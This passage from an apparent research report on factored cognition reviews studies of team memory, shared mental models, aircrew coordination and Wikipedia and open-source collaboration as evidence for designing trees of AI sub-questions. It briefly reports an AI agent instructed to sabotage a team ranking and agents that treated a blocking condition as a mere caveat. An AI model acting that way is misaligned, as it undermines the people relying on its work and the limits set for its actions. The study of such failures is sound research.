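The finding about collaboration therefore suggests that coordination matters among people who share the full context, but it isn't evidence that they could do without that context. Isolated workers can't coordinate as they go, so whoever designs a tree of questions has to build the coordination into the questions.

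A general factor could also exist even if groups were bad at everything. If every group scored 30% below what its best member could have achieved alone, the groups would still rank in the same order on each task, and the factor would be just as strong. So a correlation between group scores can't replace comparing groups with a single well-informed thinker.

The evidence also gives little support for testing a tree on easy questions first. With a correlation of 0.26, a group one standard deviation above average on the battery should be only about a quarter of a standard deviation above average on an outside task. Graf-Drasch and colleagues limited the factor to well-structured tasks, and questions whose answers nobody can check are mostly unlike those, so a good record on puzzles would be a poor reason to trust a tree's answers to such questions.

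## Studies of who knows what in work teams

Members of a team can make up for gaps in their own knowledge if they know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the idea of transactive memory, which is the knowledge divided among a group's members, together with their knowledge of who knows what. Someone who doesn't know where the candles are can find them in a blackout by asking a partner who does.

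### A directory instead of a copy

Wegner compared people who share their memories to networked computers and named three processes that this sharing depends on. Members learn who knows what (directory updating), pass each new fact to the person who should remember it (information allocation), and use what they know about one another to plan how to find a fact (retrieval coordination).

Suppose a job involves 120 facts, ten on each of 12 topics, and each of four team members can remember 30 of them. Each member is also absent one day in ten.

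| What the members learn | Different facts in the team | Facts available on an average day | Days when every stored fact is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four learn the same 30 | 30 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Two learn one set of 30, two learn another | 60 | 59 | 98% |
| Each learns a different 30 | 120 | 108 | 66% |

Dividing everything gives the team four times as many facts. Each member also has to remember who covers the nine topics that the others hold, but that is much less to remember than the 90 facts in those topics. However, on one day in three, the team can't finish a job that needs all 120 facts. And if a member remembers a fact wrongly, nobody can contradict them, because nobody else learned it.

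Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, describe how people build such a directory. They start from stereotypes, such as those about what men and women know. Later they agree on who is responsible for what, learn where the other person is more expert, and notice who had access to a piece of information first, longest or most recently.

### Couples with an imposed division

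Wegner and colleagues tested 59 dating couples, keeping some people with their partner and pairing others with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences, four at a time for 30 seconds, and had to remember an underlined word or phrase in each. The items came from seven categories, such as food, history and television. The researchers told some pairs which person should remember which categories. Partners could not discuss the sentences, and afterwards each person wrote down alone what they remembered. A pair's score counted every item either person remembered.

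| Average items remembered per pair | No division imposed | Division imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

The paper also gives the strangers' averages as 25.4 and 30.8, which show the same pattern. Couples recalled nearly eight fewer items when a division was imposed, and the imposed division did not significantly help strangers. Without an imposed division, couples did better than strangers, but the difference only just reached significance.

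Wegner and colleagues explain these results by saying that the new division disrupted an unspoken one the couples already had. Partners did agree about who knew more in an average of 5.5 of the seven categories, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 expected by chance.

Two details fit this explanation less well. Without an imposed division, people in couples remembered 18.9 items each and 31.4 between them, so both partners remembered about 6.4 of the same items. Two people who each remembered 18.9 of 64 items at random would share about 5.6. So couples seem to have done better because each partner remembered more, not because they avoided duplicating each other. (Some items may have been easy for everyone, which would hide a little division.)

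People in couples did significantly worse than strangers only in categories where they had called themselves the expert and the researchers had assigned them the same role. They remembered 17% of those items, compared with 28% for strangers. A clash between two plans doesn't explain this pattern well, because it should do most harm where the plans disagree. Wegner and colleagues suggest that spelling out an unspoken role may disrupt it, much as a tennis stroke falters when the player analyses it. They had not predicted this result, though, and it came from only 21 pairs.

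Workers who have never met are more like the strangers in the experiment, so an imposed division should do them less harm. The experiment provides little evidence about retrieval, because participants couldn't ask their partners anything.

### Radios and a written list of skills

In 1995 Liang, Moreland and Argote taught people to assemble a radio, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three to recall the procedure and build a radio. Groups that had trained together recalled more and built better radios than groups whose members had trained alone.

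The researchers also checked videotapes of the groups for three signs of transactive memory: members specialising in remembering different parts of the procedure, working together smoothly, and trusting one another's knowledge of radios. The analysis indicated that training together helped mainly by building transactive memory.

Training together might also have helped people communicate. Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky tested this in 2000 by training people alone, putting them in groups, and giving some of the groups written information about each member's skills. Those groups did about as well as groups that had trained together.

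A directory of who knows what can therefore work without shared experience if someone writes it down, which is useful for designing a tree of sub-questions. But the researchers who wrote this one had watched each person build a radio and knew which skills mattered. With an unfamiliar question, whoever writes the directory may not know which skills or facts to include.

### Remembering together and apart

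Groups that recall something together usually remember less than nominal groups, which are the combined answers of the same number of people working alone. Psychologists call this collaborative inhibition. Suppose three people each remember a random half of 40 words. Together their lists will contain about 35 different words (40 × (1 − 0.5³)). If the same people produce 30 words in a discussion, they have recalled more than any one of them did alone, but about five fewer than their combined lists contain.

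People who recall a list together typically remember fewer items than the same number of people recalling separately, when the separate answers are pooled. Bruna, Dale and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks*, list this among the classic findings on group performance, citing a 1997 study by Weldon and Bellinger. The usual explanation is that people recall items in their own order, and hearing someone else's items interrupts it. This disruption resembles production blocking in brainstorming.

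Because Wegner's couples wrote their lists separately, their scores are those of nominal groups, and they might have remembered fewer items if they had talked. Barnier, Klein and Harris, in *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups*, connect the two lines of research and discuss how hard it is to measure whether a group remembers more than its members would separately.

Separate workers avoid this loss, so collaborative inhibition is one reason to isolate them. But they also miss reminders that another worker's answer might have given them. In the evacuation task, for example, an answer that mentioned the supply truck could have reminded another worker of the fire.

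### What questionnaires can show

Researchers have looked for transactive memory in many kinds of work team. The review *Transactive Memory Systems 1985–2010* (2011) covers 76 papers. In *Transactive Memory Systems*, Lewis and Herndon (2011) list studies of product developers, consultants, air traffic controllers and anaesthesia teams, among others. They report that laboratory and field studies have consistently linked transactive memory with better performance.

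Many work tasks are too complicated for a researcher to record who stores and retrieves each fact, so Kyle Lewis published a questionnaire in 2003 based on the three signs from the radio experiment. It asks team members about specialisation (whether they know different things), credibility (whether they rely on one another's knowledge) and coordination (whether they work together smoothly).

Lewis and Herndon warn that these are only signs of transactive memory. Researchers can infer transactive memory when all three appear together, but a high score on coordination alone might mean that the work is simple or that a manager gives clear orders. Researchers also cannot use the coordination score to judge how efficiently a team stores and finds information.

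Like other surveys, the questionnaire can't show what caused a team's success, and members of a successful team are likely to say they coordinate well. A team could also get a high score even if everybody trusts the wrong experts. To find such mistakes, a researcher would have to compare members' beliefs about who knows what with what each person actually knows.

*Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* adds that researchers tend to measure teams only once, although the theory describes a process that changes over time. Experiments such as Liang's provide better evidence that transactive memory improves performance, while the surveys show that the same pattern occurs in real workplaces.

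Field studies also link transactive memory to how well team members know each other and how much they communicate. Argote and Ren (2012) conclude that it takes time to develop, and that experience of working together and team training predict it most consistently. A worker who spends fifteen minutes answering one question gets no team training or experience of working with the others.

Lewis and Herndon describe research by Majchrzak and colleagues on emergency response groups whose members, goals and tasks kept changing. These groups coordinated well without the usual features of a well-developed transactive memory. So short-lived workers may not need one, though people responding to an emergency can usually see much more of the situation than a context-limited worker can.

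### Replacing a member

A team's shared knowledge of who knows what, called transactive memory, becomes inaccurate when someone leaves. In a 2007 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, groups that had developed a transactive memory and then had one member replaced kept relying on their old arrangements. They did worse on an assembly task than groups that stayed together or groups whose members had all changed. When the researchers coached groups with a new member to think about what everyone knew, the problem disappeared, and those groups did better than groups that stayed together.

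The effect also depends on who can talk to whom. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) tested 109 groups of four on two problem-solving tasks. In some groups, everyone could communicate with everyone else. The others had a wheel network like Leavitt's, with one central member. Some groups of each kind had a member replaced.

Turnover made the fully connected groups worse and the centralised "wheel" groups better. Argote and colleagues explain that members of a fully connected group divide the work according to their particular strengths, in a way a newcomer can't easily see. In the wheel, a newcomer only has to learn to report to the person at the centre. Wheel groups that got a new member also communicated more often along each of their few links and developed a stronger transactive memory.

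This is encouraging for a tree of workers, which has central parents and constant turnover. But Argote and colleagues chose tasks that required creativity partly because newcomers could bring new ideas. Replacing one copy of a model with another would bring fewer new ideas, so a tree may withstand turnover without benefiting from it.

### Language models and their experts

A team gains little from identifying its expert if it then ignores what the expert says. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of language models could do as well as their best member. In most experiments, four models discussed a problem for four rounds and decided by majority vote.

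The first set of tasks came from research on human groups. Teams of four agents did the moon-survival ranking that Rowe and colleagues used, ranked 15 items for survival after a fire on a yacht, or ranked four candidates for student body president. The researchers gave the expert information to one agent or divided it among all four agents, and told some teams who knew what. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small and already old by 2026.

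| Extra error compared with the best single member | Expert not named | Expert named |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, one expert | 79% | 82% |
| Yacht, one expert | 56% | 59% |
| Candidates, one expert | 99% | 74% |
| Moon, knowledge divided | 113% | 110% |
| Yacht, knowledge divided | 50% | 42% |
| Candidates, knowledge divided | 66% | 17% |

Naming a single expert made almost no difference on the survival tasks. In one transcript, the expert explained that the crew didn't need a heater because they were on the sunlit side of the moon and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent praised the argument but proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise. If an expert ranks an item 13th and three less knowledgeable colleagues rank it fifth, the average is seventh, which is much closer to the colleagues' answer than to the expert's.

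Teams whose members proposed more compromises did worse on the moon and candidate tasks, and teams whose members deferred more to the expert did better. The pattern on the yacht task was similar but not statistically significant. Larger teams fell further behind their expert. Compromise also had an advantage, in that one agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not compare these models with ones that lacked that training.

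When each agent knew about a different candidate, naming who knew what reduced the extra error from 66% to 17%, which is within the margin of error of zero. Such a directory may therefore be more useful for finding separate facts than for persuading a team to accept one member's judgement. However, only one task supports this, as the two survival tasks with divided knowledge showed little or no such benefit.

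The second set of tasks used 100 questions from each of five standard AI tests. The teams were made up of various models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column below shows the share of questions that at least one team member answered correctly when working alone.

| Correct answers | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
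| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

For teams that were told who the expert was, the losses work out to about 4% to 24%, and those teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 41.1% even when teams knew who the expert was, but its range of 6.3% to 41.1% compares the last column with teams that had not been told.

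The last column is also a demanding standard, because a member can be right by luck. If four models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). The researchers also used the correct answers to decide which expert to name, which is impossible when the answer is unknown. When no expert was named, the teams were slightly worse than their best model on four tests and about ten points worse on mathematics. So finding the expert seems to have been a large part of the problem on these tests, whereas the main problem on the survival tasks was using what the expert knew.

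Pappu and colleagues contrast their teams with human teams, which they say reliably match an expert's performance once they know who the expert is. But people don't always make full use of a better member. Bruna and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and others in which pairs decided which of two brief displays contained an odd pattern. Partners with similar eyesight did better together than the better of them did alone, but this gain shrank as the difference in their eyesight grew.

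### Which worker has seen what

To assign a sub-question, a parent needs information about which workers can answer it. If all the workers are copies of one model, most of that information is unnecessary. The copies all have the same general knowledge about buses, for example, so there is no need to find the expert or persuade the rest to defer.

The copies still differ in what they have read. Suppose the town in the tram example has a 1,000-page file of offers from manufacturers, and ten workers read 100 pages each. Any of them could say that buses usually last about fifteen years, but only the worker who read page 640 knows that the buses on offer need new batteries after eight years. Wegner and colleagues describe several ways people build a directory of who knows what, and the one that still matters for the copies is noticing who had access to which information.

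A simple directory would need only ten lines describing what each share of the file contains. If it pointed to pages instead of workers, as Ought's pointers do, another copy could open page 640 and find the batteries even after the original reader had stopped.

However, anything the first reader had worked out but not written down would be lost. Lewis and Herndon describe how group members create new knowledge when they discover links between what each of them knows. Workers who never talk to each other can't do that, so the parent has to find the links in what they write.

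The parent also has to recognise the right entry in the directory. The entry "battery life of the buses on offer" would lead it to page 640, but a worker who had never heard of the thirty-year comparison might have written only "warranty terms".

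## Studies of shared understanding in high-stakes crews

Workers who don't know the larger task can't tell which facts others will need, but members of an experienced crew often pass on such facts before anyone asks. In 1990 Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, psychologists who studied military teams, noticed that expert teams can often coordinate without talking. They suggested that members predict one another's needs from a shared mental model, a similar understanding of the task, the equipment and one another's roles. With Sharolyn Converse, they later listed four things members may understand in similar ways: the equipment, the task, how the team interacts, and their teammates. Most researchers now reduce these to two, the task and the team.

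Workers in a tree of sub-questions lack much of this understanding, so research on crews can give some idea of how that harms their work, especially when something unexpected happens.

### Two pilots rate the same job

Researchers usually measure a mental model by asking people how closely pairs of concepts are related, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). *Evaluating shared mental model measures* used eight concepts from a flight-combat game, which make 28 pairs. Here are made-up ratings for four of the concepts:

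| Pair of concepts | First pilot | Second pilot | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the enemy / destroy your target | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Find the enemy / protect your teammate | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Find the enemy / avoid enemy fire | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Destroy your target / protect your teammate | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Destroy your target / avoid enemy fire | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Protect your teammate / avoid enemy fire | 3 | 4 | 6 |

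Each pilot's average rating is 3. To compare the pilots, a researcher takes each rating's distance from that average, multiplies the two pilots' distances for each pair, and adds up the products, which gives 17. The squared distances add up to 22 for the first pilot and 16 for the second. The correlation is

17 / √(22 × 16) ≈ 0.91

So the pilots have very similar mental models. But the first pilot's ratings correlate only 0.15 with the expert's, and the second pilot's don't correlate with them at all. Both pilots think that protecting a teammate has little to do with the rest of the job, so they may predict each other's moves well and still fail to protect each other. Copies of one AI model might also start with similar mental models, but those could still be inaccurate.

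Researchers also use other measures, and these barely agree. In *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, 96 pairs of students rated the eight concepts, put them in order, and judged whether each one increased or decreased the others. Similarity in partners' ratings shared only about 7% of its variance with similarity in their cause-and-effect judgements, and neither was significantly related to similarity in their ordering. Studies of "shared mental models" that use different measures may therefore have measured quite different things.

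### Similar models and better performance

Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000), in *The Influence Of Shared Mental Models On Team Process And Performance*, tested 56 pairs of students who flew missions in a flight-combat simulation. Each student separately rated pairs of concepts, and a computer program compared the partners' ratings to measure how similar their mental models were. Pairs with more similar models of the task or of teamwork later worked together better and performed better. Among pairs that worked together equally well, those with more similar models did not perform detectably better.

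If shared models help only by improving how people work together, a common briefing may help workers less when they never interact. But 56 pairs are too few to rule out a small direct benefit. The researchers also measured how similar the partners' models were without changing that similarity, so they could not show that it caused the better performance.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of shared mental models and transactive memory. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) added newer studies, for a total of 128. The table gives average correlations with team performance, corrected for measurement error.

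| | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of team cognition | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Shared mental models | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Transactive memory | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The overall figure hardly changed, but shared mental models and transactive memory swapped rank. If the 2017 analysis kept all the older results, the added studies must have averaged about 0.45 for shared mental models and 0.19 for transactive memory. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and spread out, and so depend more on a common view of the task. That is possible, but such a large swing is also a reason not to trust either ranking very much.

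In the 2010 analysis, the similarity of team members' mental models correlated 0.30 with performance, and the accuracy of those models correlated 0.34, a difference too small to show that accuracy matters more. Team cognition of all kinds correlated 0.44 with performance as rated by people but 0.31 with objective measures such as simulation scores, perhaps because raters give teams credit for looking well coordinated.

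The correlation between shared models and performance was 0.52 in project teams, 0.40 in decision-making teams and 0.25 in action teams, such as combat or sports teams, whose members must coordinate physical actions quickly. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected shared models to matter most in action teams. Answering a hard question is more like the work of project and decision-making teams, so the results are discouraging for anyone who wants to withhold context from the people doing it.

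Results from air traffic control are mixed. Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, compared the mental models of 306 controllers with safety and efficiency records from 47 airports. They measured two kinds of shared model and found that neither had a simple relationship with safety or efficiency, but the two in combination predicted both outcomes. In a later study of 43 Navy control-tower teams, Mathieu, Rapp and colleagues found that shared models of the task predicted effectiveness, but shared models of the team did not.

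Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, looked for conditions that strengthen the link. Their 107 studies seem to be largely the same ones as in 2017, and the average correlation was again 0.35. It was 0.41 in teams that depended heavily on outsiders. They conclude that team cognition matters most when little else supports performance. For example, people who share a room can notice a misunderstanding as they work. Workers in a tree can't, though they do have a clear line of authority, which may partly compensate.

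### Low on fuel over Portland

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people aboard was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its crew noticed a problem with the landing gear. The plane circled for about an hour while the captain investigated and the cabin crew prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. It then ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

The crew had the information they needed. About 25 minutes before the crash, the fuel gauges showed roughly 5,000 pounds, and the engines were burning a little over 200 pounds a minute. When the captain proposed staying in the air another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer warned him that this would leave them very low on fuel. US accident investigators concluded that the captain had failed to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to the other crew members' remarks. They added that the other two either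 had not fully grasped how critical the situation was or had not successfully communicated their concern.

Private facts go unmentioned in many hidden-profile experiments, but here the engineer did mention the fuel shortage. The captain, however, did not treat it as a limit on how long he could keep circling. In tests by Sun and colleagues, AI agents similarly turned a condition that should have blocked an action into only a caveat. Everyone in the cockpit also knew the purpose of the flight, which shows that full context alone is not enough.

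After this and similar accidents, airlines introduced crew resource management training, which teaches captains to ask for information and listen to it, and other crew members to speak up and check one another's work. In 2001 Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of such courses. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved more as the instructors intended, but the reviewers could not establish whether flying had become safer. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, and a medium effect on knowledge.

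Safety is hard to measure because accidents are rare. Suppose an airline has a serious accident once every two years, and training halves the rate. Over the next twenty years it should have about five accidents instead of ten, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The same difficulty arises in testing AI systems when the failures that matter most are rare.

### Does everyone need the same picture?

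Team situation awareness is what a team's members jointly perceive, understand and expect about the current situation. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas propose that crews build it from their shared mental models. Researchers disagree about how much of this awareness members must have in common.

Mica Endsley, who developed an influential model of situation awareness, holds that each person needs the awareness their own job requires. Where two jobs overlap, both people need the same understanding of the shared part.

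Stanton, Stewart and colleagues argue in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* that awareness is spread over people and equipment. They say that team members' views can differ greatly as long as they are compatible, and that teams should not always want to share awareness because members have different purposes. In *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System*, Stewart, Stanton and colleagues applied this view to a military surveillance plane by analysing the interactions among its crew and equipment.

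The Portland accident fits both accounts. On Endsley's view, the captain lacked awareness he needed to do his job. On Stanton's, the information was available from the gauges and the engineer, but the exchange with the captain failed. Endsley replied in 2015 that criticisms of her model rest on misunderstandings. The two sides agree that crew members don't all need to know the same things, but they would give different advice about how much overlap in knowledge to build into a team.

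*Technology as Teammate* (2016) describes an experiment by Kitchin and Baber that favours Stanton's side. Teams whose members' awareness differed more were better at detecting a rogue vehicle than teams whose members were aware of largely the same things. Several other studies had similar results. The teams with more varied awareness may have done better because their members divided the work efficiently instead of all watching the same thing. Members working on a common task can also tell each other when their views conflict. These results are therefore good evidence against showing everything to everyone, but weaker evidence for hiding the purpose of the work.

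In the tram example, the partial views conflicted, and nobody saw both closely enough to notice. A system that relies on compatible views needs a way to check for conflicts, either by giving one worker enough detail from both sides or by making workers state their assumptions.

### Practice in changing the routine

Nancy Cooke and Jamie Gorman think that researchers should measure a team's interactions rather than its members' shared mental models. In their theory of interactive team cognition, a team's thinking is an activity that happens in those interactions. *Team Cognition as Interaction* contrasts this with the older approach, which links team cognition to what individual members know and how that knowledge is distributed.

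*Technology as Teammate* reports that teams flying simulated drones improved throughout a series of missions. Members' knowledge changed mainly in the early missions, while the way they interacted kept changing for longer. The later improvements therefore probably came from better interaction, though a knowledge test could also miss some of what experienced members learn.

*Training adaptive teams* (2010) tested the theory more directly. The researchers trained 26 teams in one of three ways. In cross-training, members learned about one another's roles, which should build shared knowledge. In perturbation training, the researchers restricted the usual interactions so that teams had to find new ways to coordinate. The remaining teams had more traditional training in procedures. All the teams then flew nine missions, three of which tested how well they adapted to new situations.

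Perturbation-trained teams did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained teams gained shared knowledge and had the highest average in one test, and teams trained in procedures adapted least. An earlier experiment by Gorman, Cooke and colleagues, *Knowledge training versus process training* (2007), found that perturbation training also led to better performance under a high workload. Teams that had to follow a rigid routine did worse in one later mission. *Team coordination dynamics* (2010) found that mixed teams, whose members had no long history together, were more adaptive, so familiarity is not always an advantage.

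The 2010 results are far from conclusive, since there were only about nine teams for each kind of training. They suggest that shared knowledge helps, but that practice in adjusting to one another can help more. In factored cognition, a lack of this practice is harder to fix than a lack of shared knowledge. A designer can add a paragraph of background to every sub-question, but workers who never interact can't learn to adjust to one another. Someone would have to build the adjustments into the program that runs the tree, for instance by letting a worker send a confusing question back.

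### What routine tasks may hide

Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) provide the clearest evidence on how teams handle surprise. They put 237 students into 79 three-person teams in a tank simulation and varied the leaders' briefings, the training in how to interact, and whether the environment was routine or novel. Both briefings and training affected the members' mental models, and teams with better models communicated and performed better. Mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly in novel environments than in routine ones.

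A trial of mostly ordinary tasks could therefore make withholding context look almost harmless. Suppose that 5% of tasks contain a surprise, and that workers handle the rest perfectly with or without context. Suppose also that they fail on 10% of the surprises with context and 50% without it. Their overall success rates would be 99.5% and 97.5%. Workers without context would fail five times as often, but in a trial of 100 tasks the difference would be about two failures, which could easily be chance.

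In the tests by Wan and colleagues, most of the gaps in the language-model agents' joint account of the situation also could not be seen from their answers.

The experiments with drones and rogue vehicles show that teams can do well without maximising overlap. But everyone in such experiments normally knows the mission, so they can't show whether compatible partial views are enough for workers who don't. To find out, researchers could give two sets of workers identical sub-questions and tell only one set what the answers are for. Some of the divisions should contain a flaw like the missing bus fleet, and researchers should report those results separately. If compatible views are enough, both sets should do about equally well even on the flawed divisions, as long as the workers can report their assumptions. If overlap protects teams from surprises, the informed workers should do better, mainly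 on the flawed divisions.

The briefings in the tank experiment suggest a version of this that would be easy to run. Each sub-question could begin with a sentence such as "We need this to compare costs over thirty years". That sentence, like the year-by-year chart, would reveal the period but little else about the town's decision.

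## Records of Wikipedia and open-source software

Contributors to Wikipedia and to open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, have far more than a sentence of background. Most change only a small part of the product, but they can read all of it, along with its history and most of the arguments about it. Thousands of strangers have built an encyclopedia and several operating systems this way, which is strong evidence that people can divide intellectual work.

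### Benkler's conditions

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, called this way of working peer production. He argued that it can work for a project of any size if the project meets three conditions. People must be able to work on the parts independently (modularity). The parts must be small enough for someone with little spare time (granularity). Checking the contributions and joining them together must take little effort (integration).

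One of Benkler's examples meets all three easily. Around 2001, NASA asked volunteers to mark craters on photographs of Mars, which they could do a few minutes at a time. They made 1.9 million marks in six months. Several people marked each crater, a program averaged their marks, and the result was almost indistinguishable from the work of an experienced geologist. No volunteer needed to see more than one photograph. But this task was easy to split and recombine, because the position of one crater doesn't depend on the position of another and the marks could be combined by averaging.

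Textbooks are harder to divide among contributors. In *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), Benkler noted that Wikibooks, a sister project of Wikipedia, had produced very few usable textbooks, and that each was mostly one person's work. A chapter builds on the ones before it, so its author must know what they contain. Ought's hard case, an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook, is difficult to divide for much the same reason.

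Benkler also argued that volunteers often know better than a manager which jobs suit them, but workers in a tree of sub-questions can't choose their jobs.

### How a Wikipedia article grows

A Wikipedia article often starts as a few sentences. Anyone can change the text, and the next reader sees the new version. The page's history keeps every earlier version, so an editor can undo a bad change in seconds. Editors argue about the content on a separate talk page. Regular editors keep watchlists, which show them recent changes to pages they care about. Programs called bots do routine jobs such as removing obvious vandalism.

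A Wikipedia article lets people see what is missing and add it without being asked, as the year-by-year chart could have done for the tram calculation.

Editors catch an error sooner when it is easy to recognise. In 2004 Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave found that editors repaired half of all mass deletions within about three minutes. The following year, a false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations stayed online for about four months. Anyone can see that a blank page is wrong, but a reader had to know something about Seigenthaler to doubt a normal-looking biography.

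Also in 2005, the journal *Nature* asked experts to check pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs, they found 162 mistakes in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four per article against three. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. *Britannica* objected that some experts had received only extracts and counted the missing material as errors, but *Nature* stood by its results. Several experts also complained that the Wikipedia article they read was badly organised, as one might expect when many people each add a piece.

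Wikipedia has changed too much since 2005 for those figures to describe it now. In 2014 Kräenbring and colleagues compared its articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks. They found that 99.7% of the information in the articles was accurate, but the articles covered only 84% of what the textbooks did. When people each add what they know, they can produce a text that is nearly all true but still leaves out important things, as in the tram calculation.

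### When more editors help

Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut studied in 2008 how the number of editors affects a Wikipedia article's quality. More editors improved an article only if they coordinated suitably, and otherwise made it worse. Having a few editors do most of the work was especially helpful when many people took part. Planning on the talk page was not more helpful in large groups than in small ones.

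They measured how concentrated the work was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every editor makes the same number of edits and close to 1 if one editor among many makes nearly all of them. If ten people make 100 edits to an article, the coefficient is 0 when each makes ten, and 0.63 when one makes 73 and the others make three each. In the second case, one person can give the article a structure, and the others can correct a date or add a reference without discussing it.

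A later paper, Kittur, Lee and Kraut's *Coordination in Collective Intelligence*, supports this explanation. Extra editors helped with tasks that needed little coordination but did harm when a task needed a lot, unless a few people did most of the work. These findings are correlations, since nobody assigned editors to articles, and good articles may attract devoted editors as well as result from their work. Still, the findings suggest that someone needs to keep the whole article in mind, and that many small contributions are useful mainly after that person has set its structure.

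### More coordination, fewer newcomers

As Wikipedia grew, its editors spent more of their effort on coordination. Kittur and others found in 2007 that the share of edits to articles fell from over 90% in 2001 to roughly 70% in 2006. The rest went to talk pages, policies and other work behind the scenes.

*Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) reports that English Wikipedia's community grew exponentially from 2004 to 2007, then suddenly began to shrink. The number of people making at least five edits a month fell from over 50,000 to about 30,000 by 2014, then stopped falling.

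*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) traced much of the decline in Wikipedia's editors to the methods Wikipedia had adopted to cope with its growth. Editors used increasingly automated tools to reject bad contributions, and the tools also drove away newcomers. The community's rules became harder to change, especially for new people. The share of newcomers whom Wikipedia would want to keep had not changed since 2006, according to *Algorithmic Bureaucracy as an Explanation for Wikipedia's Editor Decline* (governancexborders, 2013), a blog post about the study.

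The tools are probably not the whole explanation. In 2018 TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill found a similar rise and decline across 740 other wikis, most of them far smaller. Perhaps any shared text becomes harder to contribute to as it grows, because the easy additions run out and newcomers have to understand more of what is already there.

The Newcomer Homepage was meant to reverse the trend by offering new editors small, easy jobs, such as adding links. A controlled experiment on 27 non-English Wikipedias found only modest gains. So small tasks help, but newcomers may mainly lack something else.

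At the start of 2026, English Wikipedia had more than seven million articles, and its editors had a new problem checking submissions. AI models can write a plausible article in seconds, while an editor may need an hour to check its references. In August 2025, the editors adopted a rule that lets administrators delete obviously unreviewed AI articles without the usual week of discussion. Software projects have had similar trouble. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its payments for reports of security flaws after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. In Benkler's terms, AI had made contributions easier to produce without making them easier to integrate.

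The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that page views by people had fallen about 8% in a year. It blamed AI-generated answers and social media, and warned that fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers. Fewer readers would also mean fewer people who happen to notice a mistake.

### Fifteen people and a web server

Open-source projects keep a record of who wrote each line of code. In *Two case studies of open source software development*, Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2002) used such records to study Apache, then the most popular program for running websites. Nearly 400 people had contributed code, but the 15 most active made about 83% of the changes and wrote 88% of the new lines. The same number of people accounted for only 66% of the repairs, and more than 3,000 people reported problems.

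The difference makes sense because a user can report that a page won't load without knowing how the server works, while a programmer who adds a feature has to know what else it might affect. But line counts don't measure how valuable the work was, since a three-line repair can matter more than a thousand lines of new code.

Other projects have larger cores. Dinh-Trong and Bieman found that 28 to 42 developers made 80% of the contributions to the operating system FreeBSD. Mockus and his co-authors thought that a core of about 10 to 15 people could coordinate informally, but that a larger one would need formal arrangements. The browser project Mozilla, their second case, gave each part of the program an owner and required other people to inspect changes.

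Users can report only the flaws they notice, and programmers may not read the code even though it is public. A flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, later named Heartbleed, let attackers steal passwords from a large share of the world's websites. It was in the public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014, because the software seemed to work normally.

### Conway's law and the mirroring hypothesis

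In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that the systems an organisation designs will copy the way its people communicate. In the popular version, recorded under *Conway's Law* in a dictionary of programmers' slang, four groups writing a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) will produce one that works in four passes.

Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reason in *The Mirroring Hypothesis* that two parts of a system rarely fit together by chance, so if they work together, their designers must have agreed on how. If the designers never communicated, their parts either don't interact or interact in ways nobody planned. Unplanned interactions can make the whole system fail, and one spoiled the tram calculation.

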